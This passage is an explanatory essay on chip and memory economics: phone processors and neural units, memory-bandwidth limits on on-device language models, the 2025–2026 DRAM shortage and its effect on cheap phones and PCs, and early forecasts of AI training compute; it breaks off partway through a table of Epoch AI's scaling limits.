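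Each new manufacturing process lets chip designers choose between higher speed and lower power. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the process it plans for 2028 will run 10–15% faster than its 2-nanometre process at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. It will also fit almost 20% more circuits into the same area. A chip of the same size with 20% more circuits, run at the same speed, would therefore still use 10–16% less power (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90 and 1.2 × 0.70 = 0.84).

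Phone makers have good reason to choose lower power over higher speed, because lower power helps whenever the phone is on, while higher speed helps only when the user is waiting for something. But speed still sells phones. In its 2022 annual report, TSMC listed it among the features that would keep sales going, along with 5G radios, longer battery life, biosensors and AI.

### How designers divide the chip

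Most of a phone chip's work is predictable. The radio decodes signals in a standard format, the camera applies the same corrections to millions of pixels, and the video circuits compress one frame after another. Specialised circuits for these jobs save energy, as the H.264 encoder did, and are a natural use for dark silicon.

Researchers at Harvard measured photographs of three generations of Apple's chips, from 2012 to 2014, and found that blocks other than processor cores and graphics took up more than half of the area each time. The technology site AnandTech later published measurements of Apple's next designs, in square millimetres:

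| Block | A11 (2017) | Share | A12 (2018) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores and their caches | 14.5 | 17% | 11.9 | 14% |
| Graphics | 15.3 | 17% | 14.9 | 18% |
| Neural unit | 1.8 | 2% | 5.8 | 7% |
| Everything else | 56.1 | 64% | 50.7 | 61% |
| Whole chip | 87.7 | 100% | 83.3 | 100% |

Only part of the last block consists of accelerators. It includes the camera, video and security circuits, but also a shared cache and the connections to memory and the rest of the phone.

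The A12 had 60% more transistors than the A11 on a slightly smaller chip. Apple advertised the A12's two large cores as up to 15% faster and its four small ones as using up to 50% less power. The neural unit tripled in area, and its rated speed rose more than eightfold. A program that can use only one core depends mainly on one large core, which takes up 2.1 square millimetres, or 2.5% of the chip.

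General speed has nevertheless kept improving. In PhoneArena's tests, the 2026 iPhone 18 Pro, with Apple's A20 Pro chip, scores 4,030 on Geekbench's single-core test, 25% more than its predecessor. Phones with the A11 score roughly 1,100 on the same version of the test. Scores have thus risen a little under fourfold in nine years, or about 16% a year, well above the 9% that Hennessy and Patterson give for general processors since 2015.

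### Apple's neural units and their memory

The next table uses Apple's stated speeds for its neural units, in trillions of operations per second. Bandwidth is calculated from the type of memory in each phone.

| Chip | Year | Neural unit | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | 2017 | 0.6 | 34 | 18 |
| A12 | 2018 | 5 | 34 | 147 |
| A14 | 2020 | 11 | 34 | 322 |
| A15 | 2021 | 15.8 | 34 | 463 |
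| A16 | 2022 | 17 | 51 | 332 |
| A17 Pro | 2023 | 35 | 51 | 684 |
| A18 Pro | 2024 | 35 | 60 | 583 |

All these chips connect to memory through 64 data lines. In 2017 each line carried 4.27 gigabits per second, so the total bandwidth was 64 × 4.27 / 8 = 34 GB/s. It stayed at that level until Apple adopted a faster type of memory in 2022. More lines would have raised it sooner, but they take up space and use power. The A19 Pro of 2025 reached about 77 GB/s, again with faster memory.

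The jump from 17 to 35 trillion operations in 2023 is probably due mostly to a change of number format. Apple did not state the format in its announcements, but its guidance for programmers describes a faster path for 8-bit numbers, introduced with the A17 Pro. If the earlier figures are for 16-bit numbers and the 35 trillion is for 8-bit ones, the 16-bit speed hardly changed that year. The increase in speed since 2017 would then be about 29-fold instead of 58-fold, still far more than the 1.5-fold increase in bandwidth.

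Apple also put matrix units in the A19 Pro's graphics cores, so the neural unit's rating no longer covers all of the chip's arithmetic for neural networks.

The imbalance matters little for Apple's first uses of the neural unit, such as recognising the owner's face. A network that analyses an image applies the same weights at thousands of positions, so the chip does many calculations for each byte it fetches. A 29-fold increase in arithmetic could therefore bring a large gain for photographs and video with almost the same memory, but language models use the hardware very differently.

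### A language model on a phone

A model with 3 billion weights of 4 bits each occupies 1.5 GB. To produce one token in decode, the phone must read all the weights and do two operations with each, 6 billion in total. The bandwidth limit in tokens per second is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by 1.5 GB, and the arithmetic limit is the neural unit's operations per second divided by 6 billion.

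| Chip | Tokens per second, bandwidth limit | Tokens per second, arithmetic limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A11 (2017) | 23 | 100 | 4 |
| A17 Pro (2023) | 34 | 5,800 | 171 |
| A18 Pro (2024) | 40 | 5,800 | 146 |

The neural unit's rating rose 58-fold between 2017 and 2023, but the limit on this model's speed rose 1.5-fold. Halving the A17 Pro's rating to allow for 16-bit arithmetic doesn't change that limit. With the A19 Pro's bandwidth, the limit rises to 51 tokens a second. Memory capacity was a separate obstacle in 2017, because the model would have filled half of the iPhone X's 3 GB.

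Apple's results are close to this estimate. In 2024 the company reported that its model of about 3 billion weights, stored at slightly under 4 bits each on average, generated 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro, which has the A17 Pro. That is roughly four-fifths of the bandwidth limit. Prefill ran at about 1,700 tokens a second, or 0.6 milliseconds per token. At these rates, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take 0.6 seconds to process, and an answer of the same length would take 33 seconds to generate.

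A phone has only one user, so batching doesn't help, and the main remedy is to store the weights in fewer bits. In 2025 Apple described a version of its model with 2 bits per weight, which would occupy 0.75 GB and raise the A17 Pro's limit to 68 tokens a second. Speculative decoding also helps.

Power would soon become a limit even with a faster memory connection. Suppose moving one bit from memory takes 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a plausible figure for phone memory. Reading 1.5 GB then takes 0.06 joules, and doing so 34 times a second takes about 2 watts, which alone is about as much as an ordinary phone can sustain. Tripling the bandwidth at the same energy per bit would take 6 watts, so the phone would overheat or slow down during a long answer.

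### Energy per computation

Progress in phones looks best when measured by energy efficiency. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, published by Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues in 2011, is the standard study of this trend. They divided the number of calculations a computer could do in an hour at full speed by the electricity it used in that hour. This ratio doubled about every 1.6 years from the first electronic machines of the 1940s until 2009, which is roughly an 80-fold increase per decade.

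A phone can sustain only a couple of watts, so its speed depends on how much computation it gets from each watt. As that efficiency improves, phones can eventually do work that once needed a desktop computer. Servers from around 2005 drew hundreds of watts, and *Ignore Previous Directions* estimates that an ordinary phone now performs about as well as one.

The trend has slowed since. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, calculated in 2015 that efficiency at full speed had doubled only about every 2.7 years since 2000, a 13-fold gain per decade. They argued that for most devices, efficiency in typical use mattered more, since typical use includes long periods when a computer has little to do. They projected that the typical-use efficiency of AMD's chips would double about every 1.5 years until 2020.

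The two measures can diverge. Suppose a phone is active for 2 hours a day at 2 watts, which takes 4 watt-hours, and idle for 22 hours at 0.1 watts, which takes another 2.2. If designers cut the idle power to 0.02 watts, the daily total falls from 6.2 to 4.4 watt-hours, or by 28%. The phone can do no more calculations per second and is no more efficient at full speed, but its battery lasts noticeably longer. Further cuts save less once idle power is close to zero.

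Koomey's measure counts calculations but not the bytes a computer moves, so it is a poor guide to running a language model on a phone, where much of the energy goes to reading weights.

### Who buys the most advanced chips

Phone chips were once the main use of the newest manufacturing processes. TSMC, which makes chips for both Apple and Nvidia, divides its revenue by type of product. Its "high-performance computing" category includes AI chips, but also processors for PCs, tablets, servers, base stations and game consoles, according to its 2019 annual report.

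| Period | Smartphones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45% | 33% |
| 2019 | 49% | 30% |
| 2022 | 39% | 41% |
| 2025 | 29% | 58% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 26% | 61% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22% | 66% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | 68% |

The first three rows come from TSMC's annual reports. The 2025 figures come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and those for the latest quarter come from 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

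High-performance computing overtook phones as a source of TSMC's revenue in 2022, but AI accelerators alone were still behind in 2025. They brought in a "high-teens" percentage of revenue that year, or about $22 billion, compared with $35 billion from phones. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by an average of a mid-to-high fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. At that rate, it would reach almost $35 billion in 2026. Phones brought in about $28 billion in the first nine months of that year, so accelerators are probably still somewhat behind or about level. AI is very likely ahead if we include the processors and network chips that AI data centres also need.

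Phone makers' spending on TSMC's chips has held steady. In the third quarter of 2025, phones accounted for 30% of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware, which comes to $9.9 billion. A year later their share had fallen to 21%, but TSMC's total revenue had grown so much that the amount was almost unchanged at $9.8 billion. Over the same year, revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion.

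These totals include both old and new processes. For the newest alone, Ignore Previous Directions roughly estimated in August 2025 that phone chips, general processors and graphics processors each made up about a third of TSMC's production. Perhaps half of the phone chips' area went to accelerators and half to ordinary processor circuits.

Phones also tend to get each new chipmaking process first. TSMC's 7-nanometre process went into all the leading smartphone launches of 2018, according to its *2018 Business Overview*. Nvidia's main AI chips used each process about two or three years later.

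| TSMC generation | First iPhone chip | Nvidia data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre | A12, 2018 | A100, 2020 |
| 5-nanometre | A14, 2020 | H100, 2022 |
| 3-nanometre | A17 Pro, 2023 | Rubin, 2026 |

Chip size is one reason for this order. New processes leave more defects on each wafer, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. With 0.2 randomly placed defects per square centimetre, about 82% of phone chips of 100 square millimetres have none, compared with 20% of AI chips of 800 square millimetres. Halving the number of defects raises these shares to 90% and 45%. Manufacturers can still use many defective large chips by switching off the faulty part, but small chips are easier to start with.

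Phone buyers therefore paid for much of the early production on processes that AI chips later used. In 2018 and 2019 together, phones brought TSMC close to NT$1 trillion, about half of its revenue, while it was expanding 7-nanometre production and preparing the 5-nanometre process. Without phones, TSMC would have had far less revenue to cover the cost of its factories, and AI companies would probably have had to wait longer or pay more. PCs, servers and consoles also needed better chips, so other customers might eventually have paid for the same factories.

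### How long cheap phones take to catch up

Buyers of cheap phones get improvements in processor speed years after buyers of expensive ones. Around 2015, Android Authority found that phones under $250 lagged mainly because they still had old dual-core processors, and that their single-core speeds were close to those of more expensive phones. Some makers were already selling phones with flagship speed for under $400. But Gruber (2020) pointed out that the Moto Z4, a $500 Android phone from 2019, scored lower on single-core speed than the 2015 iPhone 6S.

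Alex Russell, a browser engineer, has tracked this lag in his essay series *The Performance Inequality Gap*. He starts from the phones people buy rather than those reviewers test. New unlocked phones sell for $300 to $325 on average, and this average has changed little even as the most expensive models cost more each year. Russell picks typical phones at several prices each year and plots their benchmark scores over time. The lag is the number of years since the best phones reached the same score. He then allows for how long people keep their phones, and chooses a baseline device that about three-quarters of users' phones match or beat.

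For his 2026 edition, Russell used the Samsung Galaxy A24 4G, a budget phone from 2023. Its single-core speed is about the same as the iPhone 6S's, so the A24 was roughly eight years behind the fastest phones when it launched. Someone still using it in 2026 has a phone about as fast as an 11-year-old flagship. The A20 Pro is more than five times as fast on one core.

The cheapest phones can have even older hardware. While working on an earlier edition, Russell pointed to new $50 phones on sale in the US with 512 MB of memory and a core design from about 2014. Cheap phones often use older manufacturing processes, and their makers save chip area with smaller cores and caches. But low-priced phones don't have to lag. Apple's $399 iPhone SE of 2020 had the same processor as its most expensive phones of the time, in an older and cheaper body.

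The difference is noticeable on web pages because much of their code runs on a single core. In data published by Web Performance Calendar, a yearly collection of articles by web developers, the 75th-percentile result for Android users was 66% slower than for iPhone users, a gap of over two seconds. Differences in the users' networks and locations may account for some of this gap.

Memory bandwidth lags as well. The Galaxy A24's processor has 32 data lines to memory, half as many as an iPhone, and a bandwidth of about 17 GB/s. It could generate at most 11 tokens a second with the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 51 for the A19 Pro. The cheapest version of the phone has 4 GB of memory, and the model would take up more than a third of it. Rising memory prices in 2026 make it harder for makers of cheap phones to add memory.

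But phones have spread computing far more widely than any earlier machine. More than 4 billion people own a smartphone, and it is often their only computer, even when it is no faster than a 2015 flagship. If each phone had only the memory bandwidth of a Galaxy A24, they would total about 68 million TB/s, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate of 70 million TB/s for all AI chips shipped since 2022. Nobody can combine that bandwidth to run one large model, because phones run on batteries and connect over slow radio links.

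## The memory shortage of 2025–2026 and cheap computers

Between March 2025 and October 2026, the price of the same basic memory chip for home computers rose 20-fold. AI data centres were buying so much memory that manufacturers could not supply everyone else, and makers of phones and PCs had to pay more for memory, install less of it or drop their cheapest models. The market research company IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. A forecast of cheap computing based on processors alone would have missed this, because the low price of a cheap device has to cover memory as well as the processor.

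### How AI chips compete with phones for memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, both the ordinary kind and the HBM that sits beside AI processors. Both kinds are made from silicon wafers in the same factories, and each factory can process a limited number of wafers a month. A gigabyte of HBM uses an estimated two to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. A Micron executive put the figure at about three times, according to Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*.

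If a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary DRAM moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM, it then makes 80 units of ordinary DRAM and just under 7 of HBM. Its total output falls by 13%, even though it processes as many wafers as before, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte. Rojas describes the loss to other buyers as three times the capacity redirected, which is true only if capacity is measured in gigabytes of HBM. A Blackwell Ultra chip, with over 250 GB of HBM, uses wafer area that could have supplied at least 750 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for more than 180 phones with 4 GB each.

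AI companies also sign multi-year contracts. By late 2026, these and other firm AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity, according to IDC figures reported by Baburajan (2026) in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*. A phone maker that buys a few months ahead must compete for the rest. Some data centre operators secured chips before they had the electricity to run them, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

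However, HBM can't be the whole explanation. It contains no NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives, yet the average price of NAND flash rose by 63% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 47% for DRAM. Data centres also need large amounts of flash and ordinary DRAM, so they compete with phone makers for these products as well as for factory capacity.

Supply hardly grew in response. Worldwide DRAM shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were only about 4% larger than a year earlier, while revenue was 369% higher, at almost $200 billion, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Phone makers' memory costs had risen by nearly the same amount, about 350% in a year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High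 of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

### The price of ordinary DRAM

The longest-running price series is for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte. The market tracker DRAMeXchange publishes the contract price that PC makers pay for it each month.

| Month | Price of one chip |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | $8.19 |
| July 2019 | $2.94 |
| March 2025 | $1.35 |
| October 2025 | $7.00 |
| December 2025 | $9.30 |
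| September 2026 | $26.00 |
| October 2026 | $27.50 |

The price rose almost fourfold from October 2025 to October 2026, in line with the figures from Counterpoint and IDC. The 20-fold increase since March 2025 exaggerates the general trend. DDR4 is an old type of memory that the large manufacturers were already phasing out, and its price had fallen unusually low before they cut production.

The steepest rise came in early 2026. TrendForce, another research firm, first forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 55–60% in the first quarter, then raised the forecast to 90–95%. By the autumn the increases were much smaller. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that the price of PC DRAM set another record in November but was rising more slowly, and that the price of general-purpose flash fell for the first time in 23 months. Price caps in long-term contracts are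 one reason for the slowdown, according to 심's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (2026).

In November, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, as EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported. It expected smaller increases in the four quarters of 2027, of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5%. Together, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026.

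### Why the cheapest phones suffer most

In the third quarter of 2025, memory made up 20% of the component cost of a low-end phone. By late 2026 its share was 54%, according to Counterpoint figures that Baburajan reports. If a phone's parts cost $100 in 2025, $20 of that was memory. For memory to reach 54% while the other parts stay at $80, it has to cost $94. The parts for a phone that sold for $130 then cost $174, which is $74 more than before.

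An expensive phone has more memory than a cheap one, but memory makes up a smaller share of its price. For a $1,000 phone with $50 worth of memory in 2025, the same 4.7-fold increase adds $185, which is less than a fifth of the selling price, compared with well over half for the cheap phone. The maker of the expensive phone also earns more on each one, so it can absorb part of the increase, and its customers can often pay in instalments.

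Makers of the cheapest phones could not absorb such an increase. At October's price, four gigabytes of DDR4 cost $110, more than the retail price of a $99 phone. Phones use a low-power type of memory with its own price, so the comparison is only a rough guide. As early as February 2026, IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical". Manufacturers were shipping 171 million of these phones a year.

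### What IDC expects

IDC published its latest forecast on 2 December 2026. The 2025 average price and PC total below are calculated from its growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped (millions) | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Phones under $200 (millions) | 533 | – | 180 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 |

The average phone price rises by 28.7% in 2026 and by a further 16.5% in 2027. News reports have given a rise of about 30% for both years, a confusion that comes from a separate IDC estimate that the major brands will raise their prices by 10–30%. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) takes its headline from the top of that range but gives the averages correctly. For PCs, IDC expects prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

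The whole decline in phone shipments is in phones under $200. Subtracting these from the total leaves 734 million phones in 2025 and 773 million in 2027, an increase of 5%. Some of these extra phones are probably models that used to cost $180 and now cost $220.

The average price also rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no other phone changes price. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) illustrates this with a shop that runs out of its $150 phones. If phones under $200 sold for $130 on average in 2025, the others must have averaged about $690. At those same prices, the numbers sold in 2027 would give an overall average of about $586, which accounts for more than half of the increase from $455 to $682. The true share is somewhat smaller, because a phone that moves from $180 to $220 changes category but also becomes more expensive. Someone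 who would have bought a $700 phone therefore faces a much smaller increase than the rise in the average, while someone with $130 may find nothing to buy.

IDC's forecasts changed a great deal during the year. The February figures are from IDC (2026) and from Popal and Jeronimo, and the August figures are from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The last column is partly calculated.

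| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Phones shipped in 2027 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | 1,125 |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | 1,025 |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | $586 | 953 |

The forecast for 2026 shipments was fairly close from the start, but the forecast of how long the shortage would last was much further off. In February IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone shipments to grow by about 2% that year. It now expects shipments to fall by 12.6% in 2027, while Counterpoint expects a fall of 6%. GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026) calculated that, for every 100 phones shipped in 2025, Counterpoint expects 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028. The equivalent IDC figures are 75 and 78. The two firms disagree much more about the depth of the slump than about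 which phones are disappearing.

Poorer regions lose the most. IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 4.5% in Western Europe.

### Raspberry Pi boards and home PCs

The Raspberry Pi, a computer on a single small circuit board, is popular with schools and hobbyists because it is cheap. It also shows the effect of memory prices unusually clearly, since the company sells the same board and processor with different amounts of memory. These are its US list prices for the Raspberry Pi 5:

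| Memory | Early 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | $50 | $55 | $65 | 30% |
| 4 GB | $60 | $70 | $85 | 42% |
| 8 GB | $80 | $95 | $125 | 56% |
| 16 GB | $120 | $145 | $205 | 71% |

In early 2025, going from 8 GB to 16 GB cost $40, or $5 per extra gigabyte. A year later it cost $80, or $10 per extra gigabyte. The 16 GB board was no faster than before, so its higher price cut its calculations per second per dollar by 41%. In December 2025 the company introduced a 1 GB version at $45. A school could still buy a board for less than $50, but with half the memory that $50 had bought a few months earlier.

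People who build their own PCs pay retail prices, which have risen even faster. A 32 GB kit of DDR5, the current type of memory, costs about $675 in the US (Pritchard, 2026, *RAM Prices in 2027*). In mid-2025, at roughly $3 a gigabyte, it would have cost about $100. A home PC with 32 GB that cost $1,000 in 2025 would therefore cost almost $1,600 now and be no faster.

Prices are similar elsewhere. In Germany, a 64 GB kit reached €1,093 in August, five to six times its price before the shortage, according to Max (2026) in *DDR5 RAM Prices Hit New Record In August 2026*. *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に* (佐藤, 2026) surveyed shops in Tokyo's Akihabara district in early November and found only one 32 GB kit below ¥60,000. A fast 128 GB kit cost ¥550,000, more than twice as much per gigabyte as the 32 GB kit.

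The average US memory kit costs $21 a gigabyte, but large PC makers pay less. IDC told shoppers that the 2026 holiday season might be the last chance to get a mainstream laptop at a budget price, and Gangwar mentions deals on laptops with 16 GB for under $500. At the average shop price, 16 GB of memory alone would cost almost $340. Their makers had presumably bought the memory earlier or under contract, so the full increase had not yet reached customers.

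### The memory that on-device AI was supposed to bring

In 2024 the industry expected ordinary computers to gain memory quickly, because running a language model on the device takes a lot of it. That May, Microsoft announced "Copilot+" PCs, which needed at least 16 GB of memory and a neural processing unit capable of 40 trillion operations per second. Apple limited its new AI features to iPhones with 8 GB, and in October it raised the minimum memory of its new Macs from 8 GB to 16 GB. In February 2025, IDC (2025) still expected most new PCs to be able to run generative AI by 2026.

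A year later IDC expected the amount of memory in new devices to fall instead. A phone with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage might now offer 8 GB and 128 GB for the same price, it wrote in a forecast reposted in iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. Base PC models would also have noticeably less memory. According to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*, the shortage could reverse a decade in which mid-range phones had gradually got as much memory as flagships.

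The earlier expectation depended on neural units and memory, but only neural units became cheaper. A neural unit takes up a small part of a processor that the computer maker has to buy anyway. Extra memory is a separate purchase, and its price had risen severalfold.

The amount of memory in a device limits the size of the models it can run. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 4 GB. That is a third of the memory in a 12 GB phone but half of the memory in an 8 GB phone, whose memory also has to hold the operating system and other apps. The model doesn't fit on a budget phone with 4 GB, however fast its neural unit is. Apple's smaller model of about 3 billion weights needs 1.5 GB or less and still fits in 8 GB, so the shortage limits the size of on-device models more than it prevents their use. 16 GB laptops were still on sale in late 2026, so IDC's expectation fairly described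 the direction but not every product.

### Owning a computer and using someone else's

Most of the memory that phones and PCs did not get went to a few companies. At the end of 2025, five large cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. This share covers only AI chips.

The public may not be losing out, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use AI models too large for any device they could afford, often for free. A data centre also gets far more use out of each gigabyte. Batching lets a server share one copy of a model among many users, while a phone's memory is barely used for most of the day.

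At its limit of 11 tokens a second, a Galaxy A24 running a 3-billion-weight model nonstop for a year would produce about 350 million tokens. Generating that many on Nvidia's B200 would cost about $7, at the $0.02 per million tokens measured for a model with about 120 billion weights. The provider has other costs and wants a profit, but even at ten times that price, most people would get better answers for less than the cost of an extra 8 GB of memory. If computing means the calculations done on a person's behalf, the public almost certainly has more of it than ever.

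The owner of a computer decides what it runs, can use it without a connection and can keep private data on it, whereas the user of an online service depends on a company that can raise its price, withdraw a model or refuse certain uses. A school that has bought twenty Raspberry Pis can use them for years at almost no further cost. Studying how a model works, or adapting one to a language with few speakers, requires access to the weights and to hardware that can hold them. Renting a server gives some of this control, but the user has to keep paying for as long as the work continues.

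Online AI also still requires a device. Someone in a poor country who has never owned a smartphone would need a $90 phone to reach these services, and manufacturers are giving up such phones. This is the weakest part of the reply, because the people who would gain most from free online AI are also most likely to be priced out of it.

When phone shipments fall, the number of users can fall by a smaller proportion because people can keep their phones longer, as IDC reports many buyers are doing. With 4 billion phones in use and 1,267 million new ones a year, a phone has to last an average of a little over three years. At 953 million a year, it has to last just over four. People can keep a phone for an extra year, and used phones can replace some of the missing cheap models, though software companies eventually stop supporting old ones.

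### A cycle or a lasting change

DRAM has gone through shortages before. In 2018 the price of a DDR4 chip reached $8.19, and ten months later it had fallen by 64%. Usually, high prices discourage buyers and pay for new production, which arrives after demand has weakened. Some signs of this pattern were visible again in late 2026. Suppliers were cutting prices on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, but customers were waiting for further cuts, according to 서's *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (2026). Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies had put off purchases because memory was too expensive.

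Chinese manufacturers may also bring the shortage to an earlier end. Edaily's *중국칩 물량 공세·수요 위축…메모리 의존 높은 韓 수출 비상* (2026) reports that aggressive expansion by Chinese chipmakers, together with weaker demand, was starting to slow price rises for ordinary memory. The three large memory companies earn more from AI customers, so phone and PC makers have good reason to buy from a newcomer. Ma and Patterson expect ordinary DRAM to keep getting cheaper relative to HBM in the long run, and treat the 2026 price surge as an interruption.

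The change may last because manufacturers will serve AI companies first as long as those companies pay more per wafer. TechSpot reports that much of the production capacity due in 2028 will go to AI and servers, and IDC expects real relief only in the second half of that year. Deloitte, cited by Rojas, does not expect significant new factories before 2029 or 2030. These forecasts are compatible if the capacity arriving in 2028 comes mainly from expanding existing plants. The amount of memory per DRAM die is also growing much more slowly than it used to, so manufacturers need more wafers, not just better ones, to increase supply.

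IDC has said that phone makers face a "permanent structural shift" in their costs. In Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*, IDC research manager Jitesh Ubrani expected PC prices to ease from 2028 but not to return to their 2025 level. These statements deserve some caution, since IDC was wrong in February about when the market would recover. But its February forecast was too optimistic, and it lowered its forecast for 2027 phone shipments in both August and December.

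Average DRAM prices are about 4.5 times their level of a year earlier, and would have to fall by 78% to return to it. A repeat of the last bust, when prices fell 64% in 2018–2019, would still leave them 60% above that level, and TrendForce expects further increases before any fall begins. A cycle looks likely, with prices eventually falling a long way, but returning to 2025 phone prices before 2029 would take a worse crash than the last one. A sharp cut in spending on AI data centres could cause such a crash.

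The memory used in cheap phones may get cheaper earlier. TrendForce sees room for the price of LPDDR4X, an older low-power memory many of them use, to start falling in 2027, partly because phone makers have cut production. A manufacturer would still have to decide that a $150 phone was worth making again, order the parts and persuade shops to stock it. GeekRadar therefore warns that such phones may stay out of shops even after memory prices fall.

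## Forecasts of AI computing power since 2020

Since 2020 several forecasters have tried to predict how much computing AI data centres will be able to do, because AI systems have improved as companies used more computation to train them. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of calculations in one training run, given in FLOP (not FLOP per second). OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. The simplest forecasts represent hardware only by the price of a calculation. Later ones also model electricity, chip production, memory and the connections between chips. This detail revealed limits that a price can't show, but it did not always make the forecasts more accurate.

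### Biological anchors

In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report, usually called *biological anchors*, on when a company could afford to train an AI that would transform the world economy. She based her estimates of the computation required on biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain. The estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

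For the computation available in a given year, Cotra multiplied three quantities, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains:

effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × gain from better algorithms.

Each term in Cotra's forecast grows exponentially at first and then levels off. In the hardware term, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Growth stops by 2100, after a millionfold improvement. Cotra also assumed that a training run uses about a third of the chips' peak throughput.

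Cotra checked the hardware term by listing possible sources of a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from three effects of slower design changes, each halving the price. Manufacturers could spread their research costs over more years, chips would take longer to become obsolete, and production would become larger and more specialised. She called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a conversation with an expert could change her mind.

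Arithmetic is the only hardware resource with its own growth rate in Cotra's model. Data movement is included in the sixfold gain from chip design, which covers better communication between chips, and in the one-third utilisation, which allows for time that chips spend waiting. Keeping utilisation constant is a form of the uniform-scaling assumption. If arithmetic throughput outgrows bandwidth and programmers can't compensate, chips wait longer and utilisation falls. A drop from a third to a sixth would halve the useful calculations per dollar, which is equivalent to a delay of 2.5 years in the model.

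One forecasting tournament used the same measure of hardware, asking forecasters for the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's.

Cotra's hardware forecast has held up well. Her doubling time of 2.5 years gives a fourfold gain in five years, while the 2.1 years that Epoch AI measured for AI chips up to 2023 gives a 5.2-fold gain. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that she was also close on spending. Her largest error was in algorithms. She expected them to become 30% more efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient each year. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one, so her forecast was too low by a factor of 65, compared with 1.3 for hardware. Her original median date for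 such an AI was around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

### What FLOP/s per dollar leaves out

Lennart Heim argued in *Transformative AI and Compute* in 2021 that FLOP/s per dollar is a limited guide to progress because it covers only a computer's logic, not its memory or interconnect (the connections that carry data between its parts). By this measure, Nvidia's later H100 and H200 chips offered about the same value, although the H200 had faster memory.

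Heim also thought that forecasters who relied on one trend could underestimate progress. Moore's law, for example, does not cover a change of chip type, such as the switch from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, which sped up AI much more than the growth in transistor counts alone would have. He asked researchers to publish the number format, the type and number of chips, the network and, ideally, the share of peak throughput they achieved.

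Heim still considered Cotra's approach an excellent way to estimate effective compute. He identified what was missing from the hardware term, but he did not forecast memory or interconnect and so did not estimate how much the omission mattered.

### Epoch AI's four limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four resources would allow.

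| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
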